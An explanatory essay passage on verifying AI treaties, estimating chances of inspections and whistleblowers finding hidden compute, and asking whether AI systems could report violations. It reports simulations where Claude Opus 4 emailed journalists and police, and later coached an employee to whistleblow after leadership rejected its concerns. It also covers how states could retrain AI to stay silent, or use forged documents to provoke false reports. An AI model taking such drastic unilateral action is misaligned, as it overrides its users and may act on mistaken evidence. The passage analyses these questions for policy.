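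If each person again has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, the single technician would almost certainly stay silent. If the sites were far apart and three local people knew about each, such as a technician, an electrician and a building manager, 390 people would know, and the chance of at least one report would be 86 percent. But they would have to recognise what they were looking at, and a few racks of servers in a warehouse can have many innocent explanations.

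The paper also estimates how many random inspections it would take to find at least one of the sites within two years. In most of its scenarios, fewer than 30,000 a year would be enough, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out now. But inspectors could still miss a run of 10²⁵ operations.

A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce than a limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two major models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method can reliably find every cluster that small. A colleague might still know about the work and report it, unless an AI system was doing the research.

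### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI systems replace the people who might have reported a violation, perhaps the systems should report it instead. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give their systems channels for reporting misconduct and train the systems to use them, because employees may no longer know the daily work in enough detail to notice misconduct.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. A cheating state could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but they reply that anyone who did this work could become a whistleblower. That is a fair point, but the work may not take many people. If five trusted human engineers did it, the chance of a report would be about 2.5 percent in the first illustration, much lower than for the 300 researchers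 whom the AI systems might replace.

Current models can behave like whistleblowers in simulations. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 evidence of fraud in a simulated drug company's clinical trials and told it to act boldly in service of its values. In such tests, the model often took drastic steps such as emailing journalists and the police. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports on a later simulation in which Claude raised concerns with the company's leadership. After a simulated chief executive rejected them, Claude coached an employee on whistleblowing.

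These tests show that models can report wrongdoing, but not that they would do so reliably or only with good evidence. Anthropic called the behaviour in the later simulation misaligned, and the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, told the Bureau it was "clearly an example of AI out of control". An AI system that overrides its users to report a treaty violation might also do so when it is mistaken.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to make an AI system's reports more predictable. The system could use only authorised channels, normally going to the company's compliance staff first, though in urgent cases it could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone would screen the evidence before treating the report as protected whistleblowing. The scheme reserves that term for reports about the company that makes or deploys the system,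 and treats a report about a user as a question of confidentiality.

That limits its use against smugglers. If a freight company's AI assistant reported that a shipment labeled "adapters" weighed as much as servers, it would be reporting on its own user. A law could allow an exception for serious export violations, but honest customers might then worry about what else the assistant would report.

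Slavkovik and colleagues also acknowledge several practical problems:

- The company that makes an AI system can monitor and change it, and has little reason to build in a function that could expose the company.
- Attackers could use the reporting channel to extract confidential information.
- The law doesn't settle who is liable when an AI system makes a false accusation.

Someone could also feed an AI system forged documents to trigger an investigation of a rival. If thousands of copies saw the same forgery, they might all report it, and inspectors could mistake the reports for independent confirmation.

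A state has further advantages over an AI informant. It can run the system on an isolated network, so that no report can leave the building. It can also show the system fake violations thousands of times and retrain it until it stops reporting them, which no government can do with a human engineer. Scher and Thiergart consider a related proposal for countries to train their models not to help violate treaties. They estimate that it could take from one to 100 years, and they mark the upper figure as uncertain.

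An AI system that the Verifier has chosen and tested would be easier to trust than one that belongs to the suspected violator. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes using AI to search a lab's code for prohibited research and tell inspectors only what bears on compliance. The inspectors would still have to check that the lab had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI. Such a review is closer to an audit than to whistleblowing, and it would not cover a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.
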